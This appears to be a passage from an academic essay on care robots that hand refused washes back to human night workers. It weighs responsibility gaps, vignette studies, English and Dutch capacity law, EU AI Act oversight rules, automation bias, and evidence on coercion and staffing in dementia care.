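In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that some of them are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and the unmet one still holds. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will wrong somebody whichever patient she saves, and she may regret it for years.

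According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the conflict is not real, by taking responsibility and living with the distress, or by passing the choice to someone else. Passing it on often just moves the distress to another person, as happened when Facebook employed people to look at traumatic posts all day. A machine would feel no distress, so giving it the choice could reduce the total, but only if nobody then insists on holding a human responsible.

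Mrs Ward's case is much like Danaher's examples. Leaving her wet harms her, but washing her against her will wrongs her, and the night worker may face several such choices before morning. Danaher's argument therefore gives a humane reason not to call him.

Danaher limits the argument in several ways. It covers only tragic choices and reliable machines, and people must still make enough moral decisions themselves to stay good at it. He also replies to several objections:

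- **Humans still choose to delegate.** Danaher replies that they can do so blamelessly, as two farmers can when they ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field.
- **Companies could hide behind the machine.** He wants public discussion before anyone delegates a choice, and suggests social insurance to compensate people for unexpected harm.
- **Programming a machine makes the trade-off explicit, which adds to the burden.** He replies that designers can build systems that do not reveal how they weighed the considerations.

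The comparison with the farmers doesn't apply to Mrs Ward, because both farmers agreed to the arbitration and she has not agreed to let anyone override her. Delegating the choice to the robot would spare the worker distress, but the robot would still hold Mrs Ward down. Danaher's last reply is worse for her, because a system that conceals how it weighed her refusal cannot give her the reasons she is owed under the first premise.

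Her case may also be less tragic than it looks. Two patients who need the same ventilator can't both have it, but Mrs Ward might accept a dry towel, or a wash from Amina, the carer she let wash her on Tuesday. A worker who hated holding her down last week has a motive to look for such options this week, so his distress has some benefit.

Danaher is still right that the burden is real and that leaving one person alone with it is unfair. But other people could share it, for example by discussing her refusals with the worker during the day.

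### How people judge a robot that forces medicine on someone

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, asked what people think of forced medication by a robot. They interviewed 30 care home residents and ran four main experiments with a reported total of 2,150 participants, although the figures for each experiment add up to slightly less.

An anthropologist held the interviews in nine homes in southern Finland in 2017 and 2018, with residents aged 69 to 97. Each resident heard a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many were so concerned about this that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

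The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others said the patient could at least ask a human for her reasons. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that the robot was not.

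Many of these residents had reached the accountability argument's second premise on their own. The interviews don't show how they would feel about a robot that stopped and called someone, because the residents heard only the story in which the robot used force.

The experiments used a similar story, set in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses medicine that the chief physician has ordered. The nurse's experience, or the robot's database, indicates that the medicine is not essential. The nurse or robot then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician. Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about the action on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether it was morally right and whether it was inhumane.

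| Experiment | Participants analysed | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135, at a library | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Study 3 | 981, online | Competence | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Study 4 | 267, at a library | What happened to the patient | 0.56 if unchanged, 0.70 if dead the next day |
| Study 5 | 500, online | Whether a human or an AI doctor gave the order | About 0.7 on average |

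The figure for Study 5 is an estimate. Laakasuo and colleagues report a gap of 1.44, but a gap that large among 500 people should have produced a much bigger test statistic than the one they give. The two numbers are consistent if 1.44 is the sum of the gaps under the human doctor and the AI doctor.

In all four experiments, people disapproved of force more when a robot used it than when a human did. They usually rated robots and humans about equally for respecting the refusal. This difference was consistent but modest, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain (partial eta squared). Whether the nurse used force at all had a larger effect.

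Study 3 tested whether people simply assumed that robots were bad at the job. It described the nurse or robot either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. The gap remained in both cases. Study 4 tested whether people thought the robot's force was more dangerous. In one version, the patient died the next day of a sudden illness, with no stated link to the medicine. The death lowered the ratings of both humans and robots, but the gap remained.

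### What Study 5 suggests about a decision return

In a decision return, the night worker tells the robot to continue and the robot holds Mrs Ward. Study 5 comes closest, because in one of its eight versions a human doctor gives the order and a robot uses force. People still rated the robot lower than a human nurse who obeyed the same order. Replacing the human doctor with an AI made no detectable difference to the gap in ratings.

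People found force by a robot less acceptable than force by a human, even when a human had ordered the robot to use it. If people judge washing in the same way, they would accept force more readily in a task return, where the worker uses it himself, than when he orders the robot to use it.

But the robot in the story also makes a decision, because it "calculates" that it is better to obey, against the indication in its own database. In a decision return, the worker considers the particular refusal and the robot just carries out his answer. Participants may have objected to the robot's choice to obey rather than to its use of physical force. A better test, which none of the four experiments ran, would keep the worker's decision the same and vary only whether he or the robot held the patient.

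A second vignette study suggests that physical force may matter. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. A patient at home, with no cognitive problems, refuses medicine because it is unpleasant. A human or robot nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The nurse then either accepts the refusal or tells the patient that she will have to take the medicine, but nobody forces her to.

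Participants again preferred the nurse who accepted the refusal, with an average rating of 5.16 out of 7, compared with 4.54 for the nurse who did not. But ratings did not differ significantly between human and robot nurses. People may therefore tolerate insistence from a robot about as well as from a human, and think worse of the robot only when it uses force. The studies also differed in country, setting and the patient's condition, so this comparison is only suggestive.

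Soares and colleagues also found that participants held the human more morally responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30). Participants saw a nurse who overrode the refusal as much colder than one who accepted it, but slightly more competent and trustworthy. A manufacturer that tested its robot by asking families whether it seemed competent could therefore end up with one that overrules people.

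These ratings do not establish what is right. Participants in Study 4 rated nurses lower after a death that the story did not connect to anything the nurses had done, which few people would defend on reflection. In Study 3, participants approved more of an incompetent human nurse who forced the medicine than of an incompetent one who respected the refusal, but the patient's claim to be left alone surely does not depend on how competent the nurse is.

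The ratings still matter to a care home, because fear of the robot harms residents. But the residents' reasons are better evidence for the accountability argument than any of the ratings. A resident who wants to be able to ask "why?" has given a reason for wanting a human to decide, and others can judge whether it is a good one.

### Who may authorise the wash in England and the Netherlands

In England and Wales, if Mrs Ward has the mental capacity to refuse the wash, she has the right to do so, and washing her by force could be battery. If she lacks that capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows someone to wash her over her objection under certain conditions.

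Section 5 of the Act protects a carer from liability if he takes reasonable steps to find out whether she has capacity in the matter, and reasonably believes that she lacks it and that the wash is in her best interests. Section 4 requires him to consider her past and present wishes and feelings when he judges her best interests. Section 4(9) then makes his reasonable belief sufficient, so the Act still protects him if he is mistaken.

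Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint, which includes using or threatening force to do something that the person resists. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraining someone to save time for the night shift does not meet the first condition. Both conditions were still in force in May 2024, although Parliament had repealed a different part of section 6.

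The Act doesn't mention robots, but its protection depends on what a person reasonably believes. A robot's estimate that Mrs Ward's skin will break down is evidence for such a belief, but a person still has to hold that belief. If the night worker replied "go on", he would presumably be that person. He would then have to show that he took reasonable steps to establish whether she had capacity, when he was at the far end of the building and relying on a message on his phone. His position would be much stronger if he had gone to her room.

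English law, however, lets the carer decide alone. Fennell, in *The Mental Capacity Act 2005, the Mental Health Act 1983*, criticises sections 5 and 6 because they grant powers through a defence open to anyone, and so lack procedural safeguards like those in the Mental Health Act. A carer may not have to justify what he did unless somebody complains, and Mrs Ward may be unable to. If the robot recorded her refusal and his reply, her daughter could at least ask about them.

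The Dutch Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*), in force since January 2020, makes it harder for one worker to override a refusal alone. It covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability. Under the Act, washing someone who resists counts as involuntary care, even if their representative has agreed to it. Staff may give involuntary care only to prevent serious harm, and only when nothing milder will work.

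Except in emergencies, they must also follow a stepwise plan. The professional responsible for her care first looks for an alternative she would accept and consults an expert from another discipline. If they find none, they can add the involuntary care to her care plan for a limited period, subject to review by a designated independent professional. Extending the involuntary care requires advice from further experts, including someone outside the organisation if it continues long enough.

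In a Dutch care home, a "go on" button would therefore offer the night worker a choice he usually had no authority to make, unless Mrs Ward's plan already provided for it. The robot's message should state what the plan allows. The stepwise plan also addresses part of Danaher's worry, since several people share the decision and can discuss it without leaving a resident waiting in a wet bed.

The people who write a resident's care plan decide weeks in advance, without knowing why she will push the robot's arm away on a particular night. A home could use their plan to settle whether anyone may ever wash her by force, and still require the night worker to go to her room and decide whether the plan was meant to cover that night's refusal.

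## Whether the person called is in control or only takes the blame

On paper, a care home can meet the demand for an accountable human by logging the night worker as the one who decided. Suppose Mrs Ward has a bruised wrist in the morning, and the robot's log for 3.06 a.m. reads "Continue: approved by night worker", so her daughter has someone to ask. But the message he received read "Hygiene task incomplete. Approve retry?", so he did not know that Mrs Ward had refused. He was lifting another resident when it arrived and had no time to find out. He would also have been in trouble for saying no, because his manager goes through the unfinished washes with him after every shift.

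If the calls work that way, the design only appears to provide accountability. It may even be worse than a robot that acts alone, because whoever investigates the bruise will find a carer's name in the log and may look no further.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that human had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people go on thinking that it is sound and that the operator was at fault.

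One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers accidentally stopped the flow in one of the plant's cooling circuits while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Pipes that should have supplied more water could not, because a valve had stayed closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank. Because that tank remained full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

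Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The designers had built a control room that misled the operators about what was happening.

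A night worker who receives a poor message is in a similar position. He knows that something has gone wrong, but he sees it only through the robot's report, and the log does not record the decisions that left him alone with 30 residents.

The comparison is weaker on time. People do badly when a machine gives them control in the middle of an emergency, which engineers call the "handoff problem". According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Mrs Ward's robot stops and lets go of her before it calls the worker. Nobody is hurt yet, and the worker can read the message, walk to Mrs Ward's room and ask her what is wrong. The pause therefore removes much of what made the driver's job impossible, unless the robot stops halfway through a lift.

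The worker is more exposed to blame for what happens after the call, which the log records under his name. If he tells the robot to continue and it bruises the resident, he can be blamed for using force. If he leaves her and her skin breaks down, he can be blamed for neglect, and if he never answers, he can be blamed for ignoring an alert.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts mainly blamed the manufacturer, partly because the harm emerged slowly enough for investigators to find the software error before blame was assigned. The technicians also could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. A pressure sore develops slowly too, but the night worker had a message on his phone, so his employer can say that he knew.

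Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and how the American press covered them. These cases show that blame can move to the nearest human, but not how often it does.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

Experiments on automated cars give some idea of the size of the effect. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the main driver and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0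 to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both did, they consistently blamed the human more:

| Study | What participants read | Participants analysed | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | Short stories | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Dilemmas, with one or five people in danger | 389 | 3.6 points |
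| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles, US representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The gap was in the same direction in every study, but it was smallest in the study that best represented the public, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people excuse machines.

A result that matters more for care robots is that people blamed a machine less when a human could have stepped in. In Study 1, a machine that was the main driver scored 57 for blame with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In Study 2, it scored 60 with a human backup and 76 when it drove alone.

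Suppose the robot mistakes Mrs Ward's push for a caught sleeve and asks whether to continue, and the worker taps "continue" without checking. Both have made a mistake. If people judge this as they judge car crashes, they will blame the worker more than the robot, and they will blame the robot less than if it had continued by itself. A manufacturer would then benefit from an approval button even if nobody ever used it to say no. Awad and colleagues similarly fear that juries will put too little pressure on car manufacturers, and suggest that governments set the safety standards instead.

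The researchers expect the pattern to appear in other fields but tested only driving. The care home residents whom Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed mostly held the doctor or the programmer responsible, but the story used in the interviews had no night worker to blame.

It is still fair to blame a worker who knew what he was doing. If the robot stops and reports that Mrs Ward said "get off", and he orders it to continue because he wants to finish early, the mistake is his.

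### A button marked "continue" and a visit to the room

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises:

- **Tracking:** what the system does responds to the human's reasons.
- **Tracing:** others can trace what the system does to a human who understood it and could influence it, and so can hold that human responsible.

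When the night worker taps "continue", the robot responds to the tap but not to his reasons for it. He may have tapped because he assumed the sheet had got caught. If Mrs Ward pushes again, that reason no longer holds, but a robot that treats his tap as permission for the whole wash carries on. One way to test whether the robot tracks his reasons is to change a fact that would matter to him and ask whether the robot would act differently. He would have said no if he had known she said "get off". The message leaves this out, so the wash goes ahead whether she said it or not, and the robot fails the test.

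The wash can easily be traced to his phone, but he did not understand what he was allowing, so the tracing condition fails for him too. It may hold for a designer who chose to report refusals as "incomplete" tasks, knowing that workers would approve most of them. In that case, the wash traces better to the designer than to the worker.

Elish describes a similar button that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would change lanes by itself once the driver had approved the change by clicking the turn signal, though a driver can at least look in the mirror before clicking.

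If the worker goes to the room instead, Mrs Ward may tell him that the water is cold, and he can warm it and ask her again. What happens to her then depends on his reasons at each moment. He also understands what he is doing and can stop at any time, so the visit meets both conditions.

But handing the decision to a carer meets these conditions only if he is free to act on what he finds. If the manager insists that every resident be dry by four o'clock, the carer may wash a resident who has refused even though he has decided she ought to be left to sleep. Her treatment then tracks the manager's reasons, and responsibility for it should trace to the manager.

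A decision made by phone can work. A full message might be enough for a carer who knows Mrs Ward well, and some replies require less understanding than others. If telling the robot to leave her until half past three turns out to be a mistake, he can usually put it right on his next round, but if he tells it to go on, he authorises it to hold a woman he cannot see. A designer could therefore let him choose "leave her" or "ask her again" from anywhere, and accept "go on despite her refusal" only from someone in the room. The robot would then save the home less labour, but only when a worker wanted to override a refusal.

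### Whether overseers correct a machine or approve it

Even a worker who gets a good message and has some free time may start approving out of habit. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on a human to check an algorithm's decisions, and finds that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. Because a human is nominally in charge, the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility while frontline staff take the blame.

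Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the case. A care home would have to show, before buying the robot, that workers looking after this many residents do turn down some of the robot's requests.

Recent evidence mostly supports his first point. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They followed the advice only about 55% of the time, but were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission (2025).

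*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, from HCAMag, reports a similar finding from a University of Washington experiment. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were racially biased, the participants' choices mirrored the bias.

Whether people correct a machine also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

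None of these studies involved refused care. In the labelling task, the easiest thing to do was to accept the machine's suggestion, whereas when Mrs Ward's robot has paused, the easiest thing is to do nothing, and then nobody washes her against her will. A carer acting out of habit would more often neglect her than force a wash on her, unless the designer makes resuming the easiest option, with a large green button or a timeout that restarts the wash.

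Deference to a machine can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then gradually went back to deciding as they had before. A loss of skill may be harder to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing wears away the skills it depends on. If the robot does all the washes that go smoothly, the night worker sees Mrs Ward only when she is upset. After a year he will know much less about how she likes to be washed and will have little to go on but the robot's message.

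The same survey of data governance lists several remedies:

- have the human form a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation
- show a range of options
- require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing
- keep the workload low enough for people to think
- check a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes from earlier research that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its advice, but that they also like and trust such systems less. The designer of a care robot can avoid this problem by having the robot report the facts without recommending anything.

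When a resident refuses care, it seems wrong to make the carer give a reason whichever option they choose. Extra effort discourages people from choosing an option, so a home should require a spoken reason for "go on", where it wants more hesitation, but none for "leave her". It would then have to watch for residents whom carers leave wet too long.

To check for rubber-stamping, the home should compare how often a worker approves calls that were real refusals with how often he approves false alarms. His overall approval rate isn't enough. In the earlier example, 90 of the 160 calls were real refusals and 70 were false alarms. A worker who tossed a coin would approve about half of the calls. A worker who approved 63 of the false alarms and nine of the refusals would approve a similar share, 45%, even though he was telling the two apart very well. If a worker approves 90% of both, his answers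 carry no information about what residents want. Someone other than the worker who answered the calls has to review a sample of them afterwards to find out which were refusals.

### What Article 14 requires and when it applies

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

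- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for businesses. Even someone with all three could not interpret the "approve retry" message correctly, because it leaves out the refusal.

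But Article 14 gives the overseer power over the machine, and part of Mrs Ward's problem is the overseer's power over her. A robot that ignored her and obeyed the worker's stop button could satisfy every item. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it has no such rule for other uses, including holding someone down.

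Whether Article 14 applies to a care robot depends on the robot's legal category. In July 2026, European Union lawmakers took machinery out of the direct reach of the Act's high-risk requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A robot that washes and lifts people would probably count as machinery unless its maker sells it for a medical purpose. The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI in machinery should have stayed under the Act's strict rules because it can injure workers when it fails. Until the Commission publishes the new requirements, it is hard to know how much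 protection the change removes.

| Kind of robot or function | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | No, but the Machinery Regulation must include matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device that needs assessment by an outside body | Yes, if the AI is the device or a safety component of it | 2 August 2028 |
| Emotion recognition | Yes, as a listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |

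The emotion recognition row could matter for robots like Mrs Ward's. A robot that inferred from her face or voice whether she was upset might fall under Article 14 for that function, even if the rest of it was machinery. One that only measured how hard she pushed probably would not. The law would then require more oversight of a robot designed to detect her distress than of one that wasn't.

The amended definition of a "safety component" creates another gap. It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people. A manufacturer could argue that software for detecting refusals protects a resident's wishes rather than her safety, and so does not qualify.

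A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which might include robots in council-run homes, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. These rules apply in the EU, so they would affect a home in the Netherlands but not one in England.

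### What the responder needs in order to decide

The law therefore leaves it mostly to care homes and manufacturers to give the person called real control. Above all, the night worker needs to be able to leave the wash undone without being punished. A written policy is weak evidence that he can. What happened to the last worker who left a resident wet because she refused is better evidence. His manager can still ask for his reasons, and should if Mrs Ward develops a sore. But if the manager counts unfinished washes against him, he will learn to avoid them.

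He also needs a record of what the robot sensed and did, partly for his own protection. It should include Mrs Ward's words and movements, the forces the robot measured, and when it let go of her. It should also preserve the exact message he saw, because that message may have misled him, as a reading misled the operators at Three Mile Island. If he had four other calls waiting, the record should show that too. The manufacturer should not be the only party able to read the record, because it may contain evidence of the manufacturer's mistakes.

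The carer called by the robot should be able to pass a decision he feels unable to make to a named person above him, such as a senior nurse. Naming her on the rota doesn't help if she can only tell him to use his judgment, so she needs the authority to change something, for instance by sending another carer or agreeing that a refused wash can wait until morning.

These arrangements cost money, and a night worker can't provide them for himself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) mainly covers what overseers see on their screens, but it calls the design of their jobs an overlooked part of the problem. The care home should have to answer for how many residents and robots it assigns to one person at night, and the manufacturer for what it puts in the message and which button it makes largest.

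In American aviation, legal responsibility has stayed with the pilot even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying. A regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and the courts have kept to it. A care robot's manufacturer could try for the same result by stating in the manual that the responder is responsible for every action he approves. Mrs Ward's daughter could then ask the worker why he tapped "continue", but she would also need to ask the home why he was alone, and the manufacturer why its message to him left out her mother's refusal.

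## Whether handing the task back only moves the coercion

Suppose the robot sends the night worker a full message, and he goes to Mrs Ward's room and finds her wet and angry. Two other residents are waiting for him. He holds her wrists with one hand and washes her with the other. The robot has used no force, but the worker has still washed her against her will.

Critics expect this to be the usual result. Their argument has four steps:

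1. Somebody still has to do the refused task.
2. The worker who gets it is short of time.
3. Workers who are short of time use more force.
4. So the person is coerced anyway, by a human.

Whether handing the task back only moves the coercion depends partly on what the design is compared with. A robot that ignored every refusal would use force each time, so the design reduces force if the worker accepts even one resident's refusal. The harder comparison is with a home that has no robots, where the same worker would have washed Mrs Ward from the start. Nobody has made that comparison for washing robots, so the evidence on each step comes from research on human carers and on the simpler devices now in nursing homes.

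### Whether the refused task has to be done

Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, interviewed 12 care assistants from six care homes and 20 family carers in the East of England. All of them gave personal care to someone with advanced dementia.

The care assistants often left the task for a while. One described a man who was wet in his chair and would not have let staff change him "without extreme violence". They left him, although it upset them and a visitor might have thought badly of the home, and later he was fine.

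Staff also changed the task. They gave a strip wash instead of a shower, used dry shampoo, stopped shaving a resident or let him spend the day in bed. One family told staff to let a man grow a beard if shaving distressed him. When a woman became agitated in the shower, colleagues fetched her key worker, the staff member who had the closest relationship with her. When two carers were needed, only one spoke, because instructions from both were too much for the resident.

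Backhouse and colleagues found that all these strategies depended on knowing the person. A carer who knew a man's moods could tell whether this one would pass, and a carer who knew what he liked to talk about could distract him. Knowing him also helped carers judge when they could be firm. (Not everything they did was gentle. One care assistant stopped an aggressive man by telling him that men don't hit women.)

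Two family carers continued despite their mothers' objections. One daughter ignored her mother's complaints while dressing her unless they became "really forceful", because undressing her again would have been harder. Another had repeatedly put off cutting her mother's nails, then cut them as fast as she could while her mother protested. Backhouse and colleagues suggest that having sole responsibility put pressure on these carers to finish. Mrs Ward's night worker resembles the daughters more than the care assistants in this respect, because he has no colleague to swap with.

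The interviews don't show how common force is. As Backhouse and colleagues point out, people who knowingly treat someone badly are unlikely to volunteer for an interview or to mention it in one.

Researchers who asked directly about force found that it was common. In *Involuntary Treatment in Dementia Care at Home*, Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2020) combined two surveys covering 844 people with dementia who received home care. They defined involuntary treatment as care that goes against the person's wishes or that the person resists. It had been given to 45% of those in the Netherlands and 68% in Belgium. The most common form was non-consensual care (83%), followed by psychotropic drugs (41%) and physical restraints (18%). Non-consensual care includes hiding tablets in food as well as forced washing, so these figures don't show how many people were held down for a wash.

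*Routinized violence* (Goodman, Funk and colleagues, 2025) reports accounts from Canadian care homes of teams in which some workers hold a resident's hands while another washes. One nurse said that a man who kicks needs three people, because the goal is good hygiene and nobody wants him sitting soiled for a whole shift. The 29 workers in the main interviews had all experienced violence at work, so their accounts probably reflect the more difficult parts of the job. But *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* describes similar pressure on staff, who are expected to keep residents looking a certain way even when the care distresses them.

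The first step is therefore often true of what the workplace expects but not of what the resident needs tonight. Mrs Ward's sore hip means she can't stay wet until lunchtime, but a dry pad and a clean nightdress might be enough until Amina arrives. If the manager counts anything less than a full wash as unfinished, the worker will find it much harder to compromise.

### What workers do when they are short of time

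There is good evidence for the second step. Gjellestad, Oksholm and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 Norwegian home-care nurses for *Autonomy conquers all*. The nurses said that helping a person with dementia who resists takes about 45 minutes. One said she could not get through a list of 15 patients if six had dementia and resisted help in the morning. At 45 minutes each, those six would take four and a half hours.

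These nurses mostly responded to the shortage by doing less. They were strongly committed to avoiding force, and believed that only a patient's doctor could authorise it, which doctors seldom did. They described some grey areas, but also patients who went without care, including one woman who had not showered for over a year.

The third step depends on force being the quick option. It may be when four colleagues are free to help, but for one worker facing a resident who kicks, leaving is quicker.

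Larger studies have looked for a link between staffing and restraint, with mixed results. Hofmann, Schorro and colleagues (2015), in *Use of physical restraints in nursing homes*, examined the records of 1,362 residents in 20 Swiss homes. At night these homes averaged 31 residents per nurse, almost the same as Mrs Ward's home. Staff had restrained 26.8% of residents overall, but the share ranged from 2.6% to 61.2% between homes. Staffing did not explain the difference. Better-staffed homes had higher odds of restraint, but this association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how dependent the residents were.

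However, most of these restraints were bedrails. A bedrail takes seconds to put up and stays up all night, so a study of bedrails is weak evidence about whether a hurried worker holds someone's wrists.

Cho and Min (2024), in *Use of physical restraints on older adults in South Korean nursing homes*, found a much stronger link with working conditions. In data from 190 nurses in 62 homes, the odds of restraint were 91% lower where nurses had a better work environment. The difference in rates is smaller than this suggests, because odds exaggerate differences when something is common, and the overall rate was 79.5%. If the rate were 90% in homes with a poor work environment, odds 91% lower would mean a rate of about 46% in the better ones, which is still a large difference.

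*The Attitudes Towards the Use of Restraint and Restrictive Intervention* reports that some hospital studies have found less restraint where there were more registered nurses per patient, but a German study found no such link. The number of trained staff may matter more than the total number of staff.

The closest evidence on hands-on force comes from *Factors associated with staff-to-resident abuse in Norwegian nursing homes* (Botngård, Eide and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 3,693 staff in 100 homes about abuse they had committed in the past year. In the survey, 9.6% admitted physical abuse and 46.9% admitted neglect. *Elder abuse in Norwegian nursing homes*, which uses the same survey, reports that 5.8% admitted pushing, grabbing or pinching a resident.

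Botngård and colleagues found that staff in homes with heavier job demands were not significantly more likely to admit physical abuse. The estimated odds were 1.35 times as high for each additional point on a five-point scale of demands, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 2.75, so a substantial effect remains possible. They used the median score for each home, so they could not have detected the effect of one worker's very bad night. Earlier studies cited in *Factors Affecting Mistreatment of the Elderly in Long-Term Care Facilities* did link abusive behaviour to high workload and stress.

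The third step is the weakest of the four. Carers who are short of time seem at least as likely to leave people unwashed as to hold them down, and homes with similar staffing can differ greatly in how much they restrain people.

One of Botngård and colleagues' results supports the critics. Staff who often had conflicts with residents over refused meals, baths, dressing or the toilet had 2.18 times the odds of admitting physical abuse and 1.97 times the odds of admitting neglect. Some of this link may exist because rough carers provoke refusals. But a robot that hands back only the refused tasks could greatly change how much conflict each worker faces.

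### The sorting effect

If robots do the easy tasks and hand back the ones residents resist, human carers are left with the tasks that involve conflict. How bad this is depends on what the care home does with the time the robots save.

In the earlier example, residents resisted 100 of 800 care tasks. Suppose these 800 tasks are a week's work for eight workers, and that a calm task takes 15 minutes and a resisted one 45, as in Norway. The calm tasks then take 175 hours and the resisted ones 75, which makes 250 hours in all, or about 31 per worker. Now robots take over the 700 calm tasks and return all 100 resisted ones. (This assumes that the robots recognise every refusal, raise no false alarms and meet no more resistance than a person would.)

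| What the home does | Workers | Calm tasks per worker | Resisted tasks per worker | Minutes available for each resisted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no robots | 8 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 45 |
| Buys robots and keeps all its staff | 8 | 0 | 12.5 | 150 |
| Buys robots and cuts staff to match the hours of work left | 2.4 | 0 | 42 | 45 |
| Buys robots and cuts staff to match the number of tasks left | 1 | 0 | 100 | 19 |

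If the home keeps all its staff, each worker deals with as many refusals as before and has more than three times as long for each. If it cuts staff to match the remaining hours, each worker deals with more than three times as many refusals. The last row shows what happens if a manager sees that robots now do seven-eighths of the tasks and makes the easy mistake of cutting seven-eighths of the staff, overlooking that the remaining tasks take three times as long. The one remaining worker would then have 19 minutes for a task that needs 45.

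Botngård and colleagues measured how often staff had conflicts, not what share of their work the conflicts made up. Their result therefore counts against the two rows with staff cuts but has little bearing on the row in which everyone stays.

Even in that case, the worker no longer does any calm tasks. Care-home staff usually first meet a resident after her dementia has become severe, so they have to build trust with her over time, much of which they spend on ordinary washes and meals. A worker who never shares these tasks gets out of practice, a concern cited in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025). He also becomes a stranger to her, and if he appears only after she has pushed the robot away, she may come to see his arrival as the start of a fight.

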